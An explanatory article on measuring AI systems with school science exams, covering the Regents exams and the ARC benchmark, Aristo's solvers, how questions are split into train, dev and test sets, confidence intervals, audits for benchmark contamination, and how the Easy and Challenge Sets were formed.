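# Testing AI systems on school science exams: how the questions are split, which are left out, and what the scores show

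## School science exams as a test for AI

School science exams have served since the 2010s as a way to measure artificial intelligence. Researchers give a computer program questions that examiners wrote for children, count the correct answers and report the percentage. Most of the published scores come from two collections of questions. One consists of past science exams from New York State, which AI researchers call the Regents exams, after the board that oversees education there. The other is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC, a set of 7,787 questions for grades 3 to 9 that the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle gathered from New York and many other places and published in 2018. (The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a benchmark of visual puzzles, shares the abbreviation but has nothing to do with it.)

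Clark and Etzioni (2016), in *My Computer Is an Honor Student — But How Intelligent Is It?*, argue for using exams to test AI. They wanted a better measure than the Turing test, which a program passes if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. Exams are easy to obtain and mark, and familiar to ordinary readers. Their questions also range from simple to difficult, so weak systems can answer some and strong systems still find others hard. Clark and Etzioni also required systems to take the questions exactly as printed. Critics dispute whether an exam for people tests the right things in a machine, but the practical advantages persuaded many researchers.

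### What the exam contains

The New York State Education Department's *Grade 8 Intermediate-Level Science Test* (2023) is a typical example of the format. Students, most of them 13 or 14 years old, have two hours to answer 85 questions. The first 45 are multiple-choice, with three or four options each, and the other 40 need a written answer. The department's *Grade 8 Intermediate-Level Science Test Manual for Administrators and Teachers* (2022) also describes a practical part, in which each student spends 15 minutes at each of three stations doing hands-on tasks. The department uses the name "Regents Examination" only for a different exam, which advanced students may take in grade 8 instead, but AI researchers use "Regents" for the grade 4, grade 8 and grade 12 exams.

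Clark and Etzioni give this example of an easy question from the grade 4 exam: "The movement of soil by wind or water is called" condensation, evaporation, erosion or friction. Many reference works define erosion in nearly those words, so a program that searches text for a matching sentence will usually find one.

In a harder question from their collection, fourth graders planning a roller-skate race must choose the best surface from gravel, sand, blacktop and grass. Hardly any text states the answer outright, but a person can work it out from knowing that skates roll best on something smooth and that blacktop is smooth. A program that counts which words tend to appear together is misled, because "sand" often appears near "surface", "grass" near "race", and "gravel" near "graders", since graders are also machines that level roads.

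Both examples are multiple-choice questions, in which students pick one option from a short list. The wrong options are called distractors. In a direct-answer question, students write their own answer instead of choosing from a list. One in the 2023 test follows the description of an experiment in which a student grew ten bean plants in sand and gave plant food to five of them. Students must explain why the other five got none. A diagram question depends on a picture, map, table or graph, such as the plot of mass against volume from which students read the volume of a 120-gram mineral sample. A question can be both direct-answer and diagram-based. In one, students must use a drawing of a food web to explain in a sentence why a fall in the number of rabbits could lead to a fall in the number of mice.

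Nearly all the well-known AI scores cover only multiple-choice questions without a diagram, which make up 22 of the 85 questions in the 2023 test. The papers on Aristo, the Allen Institute's system for answering science questions, call this category NDMC, for "non-diagram, multiple choice".

New York has since changed its exam format. In the New York State Education Department's *Intermediate-level Science Test* (2025), students answer groups of questions about the same information. The NY Science Standards Wiki's *Spring 2025 Grade 8 Science Test* lists 25 multiple-choice and 28 written-answer questions in ten such groups. The Regents questions in ARC and the Aristo studies come from the older exams, where most multiple-choice questions stand alone.

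### Accuracy, ties and guessing

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. Under the answer key to the New York State Education Department's *Grade 8 Intermediate-Level Science Test* for 2020–21, a student gets one credit for a correct choice and none for marking two options.

Scoring programs requires a further rule, because many of them give each option a numerical score, and two options can come out equal. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced ARC, gave a system one point for choosing the correct option and 1/k of a point for reporting a k-way tie that includes it, so a two-way tie that includes the correct option earns half a point. A program that rates all four options equally on every question scores 25%. Picking at random among the tied options would earn the same on average, but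 the score would vary by chance.

A system that has learned nothing should score about 25% on four-option questions, which is the chance level. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) gives a chance level of 25.02% for the 9,366 questions used with Aristo. The figure is not exactly 25% because 39 of the questions have three or five options.

A score of 50% therefore means less than it seems to, and a standard correction removes the part that guessing could supply. Suppose a system can reliably answer a fraction s of the questions and picks at random on the rest, with k options each. Its accuracy p will be, on average,

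p = s + (1 − s)/k

and solving for s gives

s = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

Aristo's best-known result is 91.6% on grade 8 questions. Correcting for guessing among four options gives (0.916 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.888, or 88.8%. The correction lowers low scores more, reducing 41% to 21%.

The formula makes the crude assumption that a system either knows the answer or has no idea. A program that always rules out two distractors and guesses between the remaining options will score about 50%, and the formula will count it as knowing the answers to a third of the questions, although it knew none of them outright. The Aristo and ARC papers report uncorrected percentages.

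### From Project Halo to Aristo

The research behind these scores began with Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who wanted a "Digital Aristotle", a program that would hold much of the world's scientific knowledge and answer new questions about it. His company Vulcan set up Project Halo to find out how far off such a program was. Three teams had four months to encode 70 pages of a college-level chemistry textbook. Their systems then took an exam modeled on those for Advanced Placement (AP) courses, the college-level classes that American students can take in high school.

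Only 50 of the roughly 170 questions and sub-questions were multiple-choice, and the systems had to justify every answer in English, which made the test stricter than most that followed. It was also much more lenient in one way, because the teams first translated the exam questions into their systems' formal languages. UT Austin's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, a 2004 account from one of the teams, reports an AP score of 3 for that team's system, enough for credit at some good universities. *Project Halo Update* describes the next stage, AURA, a system that let experts in physics, chemistry and biology enter knowledge themselves.

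The Allen Institute for AI launched Project Aristo in 2014 with easier exams, but made the task harder by requiring the system to handle the questions in their original English. The first version scored well below 50% even on grade 4 multiple-choice questions. In 2016, Clark and Etzioni reported scores of 75% at grade 4, 63% at grade 8 and 41% at grade 12 on text-only, multiple-choice Regents questions that the system had not seen before. They added that no system came close to passing a full grade 4 exam.

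Meanwhile, the institute had opened the problem to outsiders through the Allen AI Science Challenge. The contest ran from October 2015 to February 2016 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and drew more than 700 teams. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) reports that the winner, Chaim Linhart, scored 59.31% on a final set of 2,283 grade 8 multiple-choice questions, and that the next two entrants were about one percentage point behind.

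Linhart estimated that searching study guides, textbooks and Wikipedia for matching text would alone have scored about 55%. Most of the few remaining points in the winning score came from features of the questions that had little to do with science, such as the length of the options and whether one of them was "none of the above". All three prize-winners thought that a score of 80% or more would require deeper reasoning about meaning.

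ARC followed in 2018, and about 43% of its questions came from the Kaggle set. Its makers worried that the scores came mostly from simple search and word-counting programs, so they divided the collection into an Easy Set and a Challenge Set, which contained only questions that two such programs had both answered incorrectly. The other systems they tried scored up to 63% on the Easy Set but between 20% and 27% on the Challenge Set, which was not significantly better than guessing.

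A year later Aristo reached 91.6% on the grade 8 Regents questions and passed 83% at grade 12.

| Year | System | Questions | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Aristo | Regents, grade 4 | 75% | 67% |
| 2016 | Aristo | Regents, grade 8 | 63% | 51% |
| 2016 | Aristo | Regents, grade 12 | 41% | 21% |
| 2016 | Kaggle winner | Kaggle final set, grade 8 | 59.3% | 46% |
| 2018 | Best of the first systems | ARC Challenge Set | 27.1% | 3% |
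| 2019 | Aristo | Regents, grade 8 | 91.6% | 89% |
| 2019 | Aristo | Regents, grade 12 | over 83% | over 77% |

In their 2019 paper, Clark and colleagues measured progress from the Kaggle result and reported a rise from roughly 60% to over 90% in three years. This comparison slightly overstates Aristo's improvement, because the Kaggle questions were a different set and Aristo had already scored 63% on grade 8 Regents questions in 2016. Even from that score, its share of wrong answers fell from 37% to about 8%.

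### How Aristo worked

The 2019 version of Aristo consisted of eight programs, called solvers. Each tried to answer the question independently, and the system combined their answers, giving some more weight than others.

Three of the solvers relied on search and statistics. The retrieval solver joined the question to each option, searched a large text collection for the best-matching sentence, and chose the option with the strongest match. The co-occurrence solver chose the option whose words appear alongside the question's words more often than they would by chance. The third, ACME, looked for the same kind of link using a list of 5,000 scientific terms.

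Another three solvers used methods closer to explicit reasoning. TupleInference linked the question to an answer option through a chain of short facts, and Multee estimated how strongly a group of retrieved sentences supported an option. The third handled only questions about how increasing or decreasing one quantity affects another. It used 50,000 statements, for example that a sunscreen with a higher SPF protects for longer.

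The last two, AristoBERT and AristoRoBERTa, were language models, which are neural networks that had already learned statistical patterns of English from large amounts of text. For each answer option, the network took in the question, that option and some retrieved sentences, and produced a single number. A standard function then turned the numbers for all the options into probabilities, and the solver chose the option with the highest probability. To make the numbers useful, the team fine-tuned the networks by training them further on examples of the task, first on general reading-comprehension questions and then on science questions from ARC, the Regents exams and other sources.

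These two solvers came to determine most of Aristo's overall score. When AristoRoBERTa got a question wrong, Aristo as a whole got it wrong about 90% of the time, so the other solvers seldom corrected its errors. This is probably because the older solvers each depended on one narrow kind of evidence. Search fails when no sentence states the answer, and a chain of facts fails when one of the facts is missing. A language model already has a broad range of associations and paraphrases from its earlier training, and it can also use whatever the search finds. It learns how to weigh all this evidence from thousands of practice questions.

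The fine-tuned network's higher score is harder to interpret than the retrieval solver's. When the retrieval solver gets a question right, it has found a sentence in the collection that resembles the question and the option it chose. Clark and colleagues acknowledged that the fine-tuned network's use of the retrieved sentences was hard to interpret.

### Scores in 2026

Newer models have surpassed the 2019 results. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for 16 language models on the ARC Challenge Set, the part on which the first systems had done no better than guessing. When instructed to reason before answering, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 95.4% and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B 95.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano scored 95.1% when it answered directly. All three are small models, well below the strongest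 systems of 2026, yet each got fewer than 60 of the 1,172 questions wrong, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher.

The scores also depended on how Sassella and colleagues posed the questions and extracted the answers. gpt-oss-20b dropped to 88.1% without the instruction to reason, and an Italian model, LLaMAntino-3-ANITA-8B, rose from 45.7% to 75.4% with it. The researchers nonetheless chose the Challenge Set as their test of reasoning because, they said, it was the most popular benchmark in that category.

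A teacher who sees a student score 95% on a science exam will normally assume that the student understands most of the science. What can we conclude when a language model gets the same score?

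## Splitting questions into train, dev and test sets

When teachers treat a score of 95% as a sign of understanding, they assume the student had not seen the questions beforehand. To test AI systems on unseen questions too, researchers split a collection of questions into three sets. A system learns from the train set. Researchers use the dev (development) set to compare versions of the system and choose its settings, such as how long to train it. They save the test set for the final score.

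The dev set is necessary because picking the best of several versions of a program inflates the chosen version's score. Suppose a team tests ten versions on the same 119 questions, and each version can answer 80% of science questions. If the versions make unrelated errors, the highest score will be about 86% on average. Reporting that figure would overstate the program's ability by six points. A fresh set of questions, used only after the team has chosen a version, removes the bias.

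Reading the test questions can also make the test score misleading. To find out why Aristo failed, Clark and colleagues examined 30 of the 248 questions that it got wrong in the dev set. If they had studied its mistakes on the test set instead, they could have fixed those mistakes and raised the final score without making Aristo any better at new questions.

For the 2019 version of Aristo they divided their questions as follows:

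| Questions | Train | Dev | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regents, grade 4 | 127 | 20 | 109 | 256 |
| Regents, grade 8 | 125 | 25 | 119 | 269 |
| Regents, grade 12 | 665 | 282 | 632 | 1,579 |
| ARC Easy Set | 2,251 | 570 | 2,376 | 5,197 |
| ARC Challenge Set | 1,119 | 299 | 1,172 | 2,590 |

ARC includes the Regents questions for grades 4 and 8, so the rows add up to more than the 9,366 different questions in the collection. High scores on ARC and on the grade 8 Regents questions are therefore not entirely independent, and a system that trains on ARC's train set also trains on old Regents exams. But the overlap is small, since the 525 Regents questions make up about 7% of ARC. Of the 3,211 grade 8 questions that Clark and colleagues counted when they introduced ARC, only 269 come from New York's exams.

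The test sets hold at least 40% of the questions in every row. This leaves fewer questions to learn from but makes the final scores more precise. The Regents dev sets for grades 4 and 8 are very small. With 25 questions, one answer moves the score by four points, which is too coarse for choosing between two good versions of a system. This mattered less for Aristo than it might have, because the team ran one system on all five collections without adjusting it for each.

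### Keeping each exam whole

The Aristo team put each Regents exam entirely into train, dev or test. A grade 8 exam has 20-odd multiple-choice questions without a diagram, so the 119 test questions amount to five or six exams and the 25 dev questions to about one.

Each exam was kept whole within one of the three sets, because a random division would have scattered its questions across all of them. Questions from one exam often share authors and similar wording, and one can reveal the answer to another. For example, an exam might ask for the name of the process by which wind and water move soil, and a later question might begin by mentioning "erosion of soil by a river". A student can use that hint too, but only while taking the exam. A system trained on the second question would already have learned the hint before it was tested on the first. When exams are kept whole, the system, like a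 student, is tested on an exam it has not seen. This matters even more for New York's redesigned exams, in which several questions concern the same information.

Researchers who study memorisation face the same choice. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had a language model write documents about invented events, so that the models they later trained could not have learned the facts beforehand. In one split, they held out all the material on a third of the events. In another, they held out a few documents about every event, and these closely resembled the training documents in content and style. A model can do well on these few documents by using facts from training documents about the same events. Scattering an exam's questions across the train, dev and test sets would create the same opportunity.

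The rest of ARC could not be split by whole exams because the questions came without a record of which exam each belonged to. Finding them had taken months of searching in many places, since most examination boards release only limited practice tests. Neighbouring questions from one exam can therefore end up in both the train and test sets without anyone knowing. Grouping questions by exam prevents this only for the 7% of ARC that comes from the Regents exams.

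It also leaves a problem that Davis (2014) pointed out in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research*, before Aristo had any notable results. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, noticed that the grade 4 Regents exam uses very similar questions from year to year. He warned that scores will probably be unrealistically high if researchers take both their training and their test questions from a collection that spans several years. He did not measure how often the questions recur.

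Keeping exams whole does not stop similar questions from appearing in both the train and test sets, because the 2013 exam can be in one and the 2014 exam in the other. One question on the 2011 exam asks why a bicycle moves faster on a smooth road than on a rough one, and the expected answer is that the smooth road has less friction. The roller-skating question that Clark and Etzioni used as an example of a hard one depends on much the same idea, so a system trained on the bicycle question has had help with it. Researchers could remove the closest pairs, but they would have to decide how similar two questions must be to count as too close.

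Whether the repetition is a flaw depends on what the score is meant to predict. Students also practise on past papers, and a system that does well on held-out Regents exams will probably do well on next year's. The score is a less reliable guide to how the system would do on kinds of science questions that the Regents exams seldom include.

### How much a score can vary by luck

Even a perfect split leaves some uncertainty in the scores, because a test set is only a sample of the questions examiners could have asked. Aristo's 91.6% at grade 8 corresponds to 109 correct answers out of 119, and two more mistakes would have lowered it to 89.9%.

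Statisticians express this uncertainty as an interval. If a system answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error, which is the typical size of the variation due to luck, is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For Aristo this gives √(0.916 × 0.084/119), or about 2.5 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives the usual 95% interval, but the method is unreliable for small samples with scores near 100%. Wilson's formula works better there:

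(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The interval for Aristo's accuracy runs from about 85% to 95%. Aristo scored more than 90% on these questions, but this is weak evidence that it would do so on grade 8 questions in general. A system whose true accuracy was 90% would get 109 or more of the 119 right about one time in three.

The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the formula treats the 119 questions as independent draws, although they come from only five or six exams. If a system does better on some exams than on others, the choice of exams adds variation that the formula does not include.

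Larger test sets give narrower confidence intervals. ARC's Challenge Set has 1,172 test questions. If a program guesses among four options on each, its score has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75/1172), or about 1.3 percentage points, and will fall within about 2.5 points of 25% in 95% of cases. The best of the first systems scored 27.1%, which is inside that range.

At a score of 95%, the margin of error shrinks to about 1.2 points, but the differences between models shrink too. In 2026, gpt-oss-20b scored 95.4% and Qwen3-8B scored 95.1%, a difference of about four questions. Because both models answered the same questions, the comparison is more precise than their separate margins suggest, but chance can still easily account for a difference that small.

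### The retest on newer exams

By 2019 the Aristo team had tracked its progress for years on the same hidden test set of 119 questions. Each measurement gave the team a chance to keep changes that happened to work on those questions. Keeping such changes is called overfitting, and it can happen even if nobody looks at the questions.

To check for it, Clark and colleagues ran Aristo on the Regents exams from 2017, 2018 and 2019, which were not available when the project began and were in none of their question sets. Aristo averaged 92.8% on the three grade 4 exams and 93.3% on the three grade 8 exams.

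Aristo scored slightly higher than 91.6% on the new exams, whereas its score should have dropped if the 91.6% had depended heavily on overfitting. The result also makes it unlikely that Aristo had learned the answers to particular test questions during fine-tuning. But three exams contain only about 60 suitable questions per grade, so the check could have revealed a ten-point drop but would probably have missed a three-point drop.

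The new exams belong to the same series as the old ones, so if New York's examiners repeat themselves, as Davis observed, that helped Aristo in the retest too. The retest also doesn't show that every question was new to the language models inside Aristo. RoBERTa, the stronger of the two, came out in 2019 and was trained on a large amount of text, much of it from the web, where New York publishes its past exams. That text could have included the 2017 and 2018 exams, but is much less likely to have included the 2019 ones.

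### From fine-tuning to worked examples

Aristo's networks learned from the train sets through fine-tuning, which adjusted the numbers inside the networks question by question. Most later systems instead use few-shot prompting, in which researchers begin a language model's input with a few solved questions, usually from the train set, and then add the question they want it to answer. The examples guide the model's answer but don't change the numbers inside it.

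*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used five such examples for each ARC question. One is a question about which skin surface will produce the most heat when George rubs his hands to warm them, followed by the answer, dry palms, in the format the model should copy. Five examples can show the model the format, but they can hardly teach it the science needed for a test of 1,172 questions. In many evaluations the model gets no examples, so almost everything it knows about science comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text.

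Developers have also used the train questions to help choose pretraining text. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026), in *FLUX*, compared the train sets of nine benchmarks, including both parts of ARC, with about a million web documents. They scored each document by its similarity in meaning to the closest benchmark question. Then they trained a small program to recognise the top 10% and used it, alongside an existing quality filter, to select documents for pretraining. A model trained on the selected text scored 37.2% on ARC's Challenge Set, compared with 34.3% for one trained on text from a rival method. But the two methods differed in several other ways, and a gap of this size could be due to chance.

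Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of selection more carefully in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*. They ranked the documents in a large web collection by how well their word frequencies matched those of seven benchmarks, again including both parts of ARC, and kept the best-matching 20%. They then trained one set of models on this text and another on a random selection of the same size. Average accuracy on the seven benchmarks was 62.5% for the models trained on matched text and 58.9% for those trained on the random selection. On four other benchmarks, the two averages were about the same, at 46.2% and 46.6%.

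The word counts that Kim and colleagues used for the ranking included the test questions. But when they recalculated the counts from the train questions alone, the selected text matched almost as well. A developer can therefore raise a test score by choosing text that resembles the train questions, without looking at any test questions. This is Davis's problem on a much larger scale. A held-out test set measures how well a system handles new questions of a familiar kind, and developers can now make a system more familiar with one kind of question than with others.

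### Test questions in the training text

Unless researchers control everything a system learns from, splitting the questions does not guarantee that the test questions are new to it. Researchers controlled Aristo's practice questions, but they lack that control over a current model's pretraining text, because it contains trillions of words, too many for anyone to read, and much of it comes from the web.

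School exam questions are easy to find online. New York posts past exams with their answer keys, and anyone can download ARC with the correct answers. Questions also appear in research papers. The bicycle question is in Davis's paper with all four options, and again in the paper that introduced ARC, where the right answer is marked "correct".

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training text. A contaminated model may reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out. Researchers mainly check for contamination by searching the training text for the questions, comparing scores on questions that they did and did not find there, or testing whether the model can write the questions out.

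#### Counting shared word sequences

The most direct audit is to search the training text for passages that also occur in the test. Kim and colleagues searched up to a million documents from each of four web collections that developers use for pretraining. They compared these documents with the full text of each question and its options in 12 benchmarks, looking for shared sequences of 13 words, which seldom recur by accident.

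In any one collection, they found at most two of the 2,590 questions in ARC's Challenge Set (0.08%) and three of the 5,197 in its Easy Set (0.06%). In one of the same collections, they found matches for 11% of the questions in BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about short passages. But BoolQ includes the passages with its questions, and a match with a passage does not reveal the answer.

But a million documents is a small sample, since one of the four collections has 630 million. Kim and colleagues later checked every scored test question for sequences shared with the two collections they used in their main experiments. In each collection, they found matches for 10 of ARC's 3,548 test questions.

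Before training their models, Gowtham and colleagues searched about 62 million documents for exact and nearly exact matches to benchmark questions. They counted 29 matching questions from the Challenge Set in 23 documents and 37 from the Easy Set in 21 documents, and removed these documents. Across all nine benchmarks, only 243 of the 62 million documents contained a match, a rate they called negligible. That is true as a share of the training text, but the effect on a score depends on the share of test questions that matched. If every match was a different test question, the matches would make up 2.5% of the Challenge Set's test questions and 1.6% of the Easy Set's.

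Those 62 million documents contained about 60 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. Some current models train on tens of trillions of tokens, so their training text is likely to contain more ARC questions. The number of questions will not grow in proportion to the amount of text, because the same questions will appear repeatedly.

A more serious weakness of counting is that it finds only copies with nearly the same wording. If a study website asked why a bike goes faster on a smooth street and explained that there is less friction, a search for the original 13-word sequences would miss it. The search would also miss translations. It might miss a ten-word question if the website listed the options in a different order, because no run of 13 words would match. Outsiders can search only the text that a developer makes available.

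#### Comparing scores on clean and overlapping questions

A question that appears in the training text may not have helped the model. The model may not have learned it from a single appearance among billions of sentences, or may have been able to answer it anyway. A second kind of audit therefore compares a model's accuracy on questions that overlap with its training text to its accuracy on questions that do not.

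In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked two small language models for contamination. For each question, they calculated the share of tokens that belonged to a sequence also found in the training text, first with sequences of 13 tokens and then with sequences of 20. They called questions with less than 20% overlap "clean" and those with at least 80% "dirty". Two broader groups were "not clean" (at least 20%) and "not dirty" (less than 80%). The researchers would conclude that contamination had raised a score only if all four groups differed from the average by more than two standard errors.

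They found no such effect on ARC's Challenge Set, where the larger model scored 81.9%. They did find one on DROP, a reading comprehension test, where the same model scored 81.1% on the clean questions and 85.5% on the dirty ones. That effect was no longer significant with 20-token sequences.

For ARC, the test detects only large leaks. If some of the Challenge Set's 1,172 test questions were in the training text word for word, and the model answered all of them correctly, about 140 would have to have leaked before the score on the remaining questions fell two standard errors below the average. The test would miss a leak of 29 questions, the number that Gowtham and colleagues found in their own training text. A leak of that size would also have little effect on the score. It would add at most 2.5 points, if the model could answer none of those questions without having seen them, and a model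 that scores 82% would get most of them right anyway.

The two groups of questions may also differ in ways other than contamination. Questions about well-known facts are probably more common on the web, and they may be easier. The model would then score higher on overlapping questions even if it had memorized none of them.

Kim and colleagues avoided this difficulty by deleting every document that shared a 13-word sequence with any of their 12 benchmarks and training new models from scratch. The deleted documents made up 0.13% of one collection. Average accuracy on the seven target benchmarks barely changed, falling from 62.4% to 62.2% for the model trained on matched text and rising from 58.3% to 58.8% for the model trained on a random selection. Copied questions therefore accounted for little of the advantage of training on matched text.

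This is stronger evidence than comparing two groups of questions, because it changes the training text itself. But it depends on the same word-matching search, so paraphrased questions would have remained in the text for both rounds of training. Kim and colleagues could afford to train a model with 1.34 billion adjustable numbers twice, but doing the same with a leading commercial model would cost far more.

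#### Seeing whether a model can write out the questions

The third kind of audit needs no access to the training text. If a model can reproduce a test question without being given it, the question was almost certainly in that text.

Qin and colleagues tried this in November 2026 with 20 benchmarks, including both parts of ARC. They call the presence of test questions in the training data "benchleaking". They examined four publicly available base models, which are language models that have been pretrained but not yet trained to behave as assistants. Each model received three to eight solved examples, depending on the benchmark, and then a test question. Normally the software stops the model once it has answered, but the researchers let it continue. A base model will then often produce more questions and answers in the same format. In some cases these were the next questions in the test set,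 word for word.

The researchers counted a question only if the model reproduced its full text, every option and the correct answer, and they ignored everything that had been in the input. They also recalculated each model's score with the reproduced questions marked wrong:

| Base model | Challenge Set questions reproduced | Original score | Score with those marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
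| Hy3-preview | 0% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 2.7% | 98.0% | 95.3% |

ERNIE reproduced fewer than 0.1% of the Easy Set questions, and the other three models reproduced none. ERNIE reproduced far more of some other benchmarks than of ARC, including 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, another collection of elementary science questions, and 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval.

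The adjusted score makes ERNIE look worse on ARC than the evidence warrants. The 2.7% corresponds to 32 questions that the model could write out, all of which it answered correctly in the normal test. Marking them wrong assumes that it would otherwise have failed every one. If we leave them out instead, ERNIE answered 1,117 of the remaining 1,140 questions correctly, which is still 98.0%. These 32 questions therefore do not explain its lead over the other models.

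The model's training data may have included many more than 32 ARC questions, however. When Qin and colleagues looked for the question text alone, without the options or the answer, the share rose from 2.7% to 5.5%. They did not count paraphrases, and they noted that finding no matches does not show that the training data were clean. A model trained on nearly all of OpenBookQA may well have also been trained on ARC in a form that this method did not detect.

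Models can also learn what a text says without being able to recite it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that a model can memorise exact wording under different conditions from those in which it learns facts. This matters for a science exam because a model needs only the right answer. It could have learned from a copy of the bicycle question that smooth roads mean less friction, yet be unable to reproduce the sentence it learned this from.

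Later training can further hide the evidence of contamination. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models on test questions from mathematics and science benchmarks, together with worked reasoning. The models' scores rose sharply, but most methods for detecting contamination did little better than chance. ARC was not among the benchmarks, but the same technique could be applied to it.

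A new exam avoids most of these difficulties if the model finished training before the exam became public. New York still sets a new exam every year, but the format has changed so much that a score on it would not be directly comparable with Aristo's 91.6% or with any score on ARC.

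## Sorting questions into Easy and Challenge Sets

Even when every test question is new to a system, a high score may come mostly from easy questions, which are common on school exams. In 2019 Clark and colleagues reported the scores of Aristo's two simplest programs, each working alone, on the Regents test questions. At grade 8, the retrieval solver scored 66.6% and the co-occurrence solver 69.1%. Both scored almost as high at grade 4 and fell below 50% only at grade 12.

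When simple programs can answer so many questions, an overall score can rise without any progress on the hard ones. Suppose two-thirds of an exam is easy. A system that answers 70% of the easy questions correctly and guesses among four options on the hard ones will score 55%. If it improves to 90% on the easy questions, its overall score rises to 68%, although it is still guessing on every hard question.

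Clark and colleagues divided ARC in two because they thought such scores encouraged researchers to keep refining search and word-counting programs and to neglect the questions those programs could not answer. They put the questions that both solvers got wrong into the Challenge Set, and the questions that at least one solver got right into the Easy Set.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes how two models can get nearly the same score on a benchmark made up mostly of easy questions, even though one is clearly better at hard ones.

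### How the two filters work

Both solvers come from *Combining Retrieval, Statistics, and Inference to Answer Elementary Science Questions* by Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2016), where they were parts of a larger system. To sort ARC, both used the Waterloo corpus, which contains about 50 billion tokens of web text.

The retrieval solver checks whether the text states an answer outright:

1. It joins the question to one of the options and sends the result to a search engine as a query.
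2. The search engine scores sentences by how well their words match the query. Rare words generally count for more than common ones.
3. The solver takes the score of the best-matching sentence that shares at least one word with the question and at least one with the option. Very common words such as "the" do not count.
4. It does the same for every option and picks the one with the highest score.

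Without the word-overlap condition in step 3, a sentence that closely matched the question could count in favour of an option it never mentioned.

The co-occurrence solver doesn't look for a statement of the answer. It measures how strongly the words of the question are associated with the words of each option, using a quantity called pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

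Here x is a word or phrase from the question and y is one from the option. The numerator, p(x, y), is the probability that both appear within the same stretch of ten words. The denominator is what that probability would be if x and y appeared independently.

Suppose "barometer" appears in one of every 100,000 such stretches and "pressure" in one of every 1,000. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in one of every 100 million. If they actually appear together in one of every 200,000, the ratio is 500 and the PMI, its natural logarithm, is about 6.2. Unrelated words have a ratio of 1 and a PMI of zero, and words that appear together less often than they would by chance have a negative PMI.

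The solver breaks the question and each answer option into single words, phrases of two or three words, and pairs of words with a gap between them. For each option, it calculates the PMI between every piece of the question and every piece of the option, then averages the results. It picks the option with the highest average. In a long question, many uninformative pairings can therefore dilute the effect of a few informative ones.

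Neither program analyses grammar. One Challenge question asks which item is not made from a material grown in nature: a cotton shirt, a wooden chair, a plastic spoon or a grass basket. The word "not" reverses the answer, but it hardly affects either calculation.

### Two questions in the filters

An ARC question asks which property of air a barometer measures: speed, pressure, humidity or temperature. The retrieval solver picks "pressure" because it finds sentences such as "Air pressure is measured with a barometer", which almost repeat the question. The co-occurrence solver also picks "pressure", because the word appears unusually often near "barometer" and "air". Both solvers are right, and a correct answer from either would have been enough to put the question in the Easy Set.

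In another question, students choose which property of a mineral a person can determine just by looking at it: lustre, mass, weight or hardness. The answer is lustre, which is how a surface reflects light. The retrieval solver gets this wrong because the collection has no sentence close to the full statement. The co-occurrence solver gets it wrong because "mineral" appears unusually often with wrong options such as "hardness" and "mass". The question therefore went into the Challenge Set. A student can answer it by combining the definition of lustre with the fact that people can see reflected light.

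### The first scores

Clark and colleagues then tested the two solvers and several other systems on both sets:

| System | Challenge Set | Easy Set |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval solver, original text | 1.02% | 74.48% |
| Co-occurrence solver, original text | 2.03% | 77.82% |
| Retrieval solver, new text | 20.26% | 62.55% |
| TupleInference | 23.83% | 60.81% |
| DecompAttn | 24.34% | 58.27% |
| Guessing | 25.02% | 25.02% |
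| DGEM-OpenIE | 26.41% | 57.45% |
| BiDAF | 26.54% | 50.11% |
| TableILP | 26.97% | 36.15% |
| DGEM | 27.11% | 58.97% |

The two solvers used to define the Challenge Set necessarily score almost nothing on it. Their scores are above zero only because Clark and colleagues kept some questions on which a solver had rated the correct option equal to another, and such a tie earns partial credit.

DecompAttn and the two versions of DGEM are neural networks that estimate whether a retrieved sentence implies a statement that combines the question with an answer option. BiDAF, a network built for reading comprehension, selects a phrase from a paragraph of retrieved sentences and chooses the option that overlaps most with that phrase. TableILP looks for connections in tables of science facts. It has the lowest Easy Set score apart from guessing, probably because its tables cover too little of the science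 in the questions.

#### Why new text raised the retrieval score

Clark and colleagues changed only the text that the retrieval solver searched, and its score rose from about 1% to 20.26%. They replaced the Waterloo corpus with the ARC Corpus, a collection of 14 million science-related sentences they had gathered from the web.

The original score was near zero because the Challenge Set contains only questions that the solver got wrong with the original text. With different text, the solver finds different sentences and changes some of its answers, sometimes to correct ones. Even random strings would have raised its score to about 25%, because the solver would have been guessing. Its score stayed below 25%, probably because some of the same wrong options matched sentences in both collections.

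The solver's overall accuracy, weighted by the number of test questions in each set, fell from 50.2% with the original text to 48.6% with the new text. Its Easy Set score fell by 12 points, while its Challenge Set score rose by 19. Part of the original gap between the sets therefore came from using the solver's own answers to divide the questions.

#### Why other systems failed too

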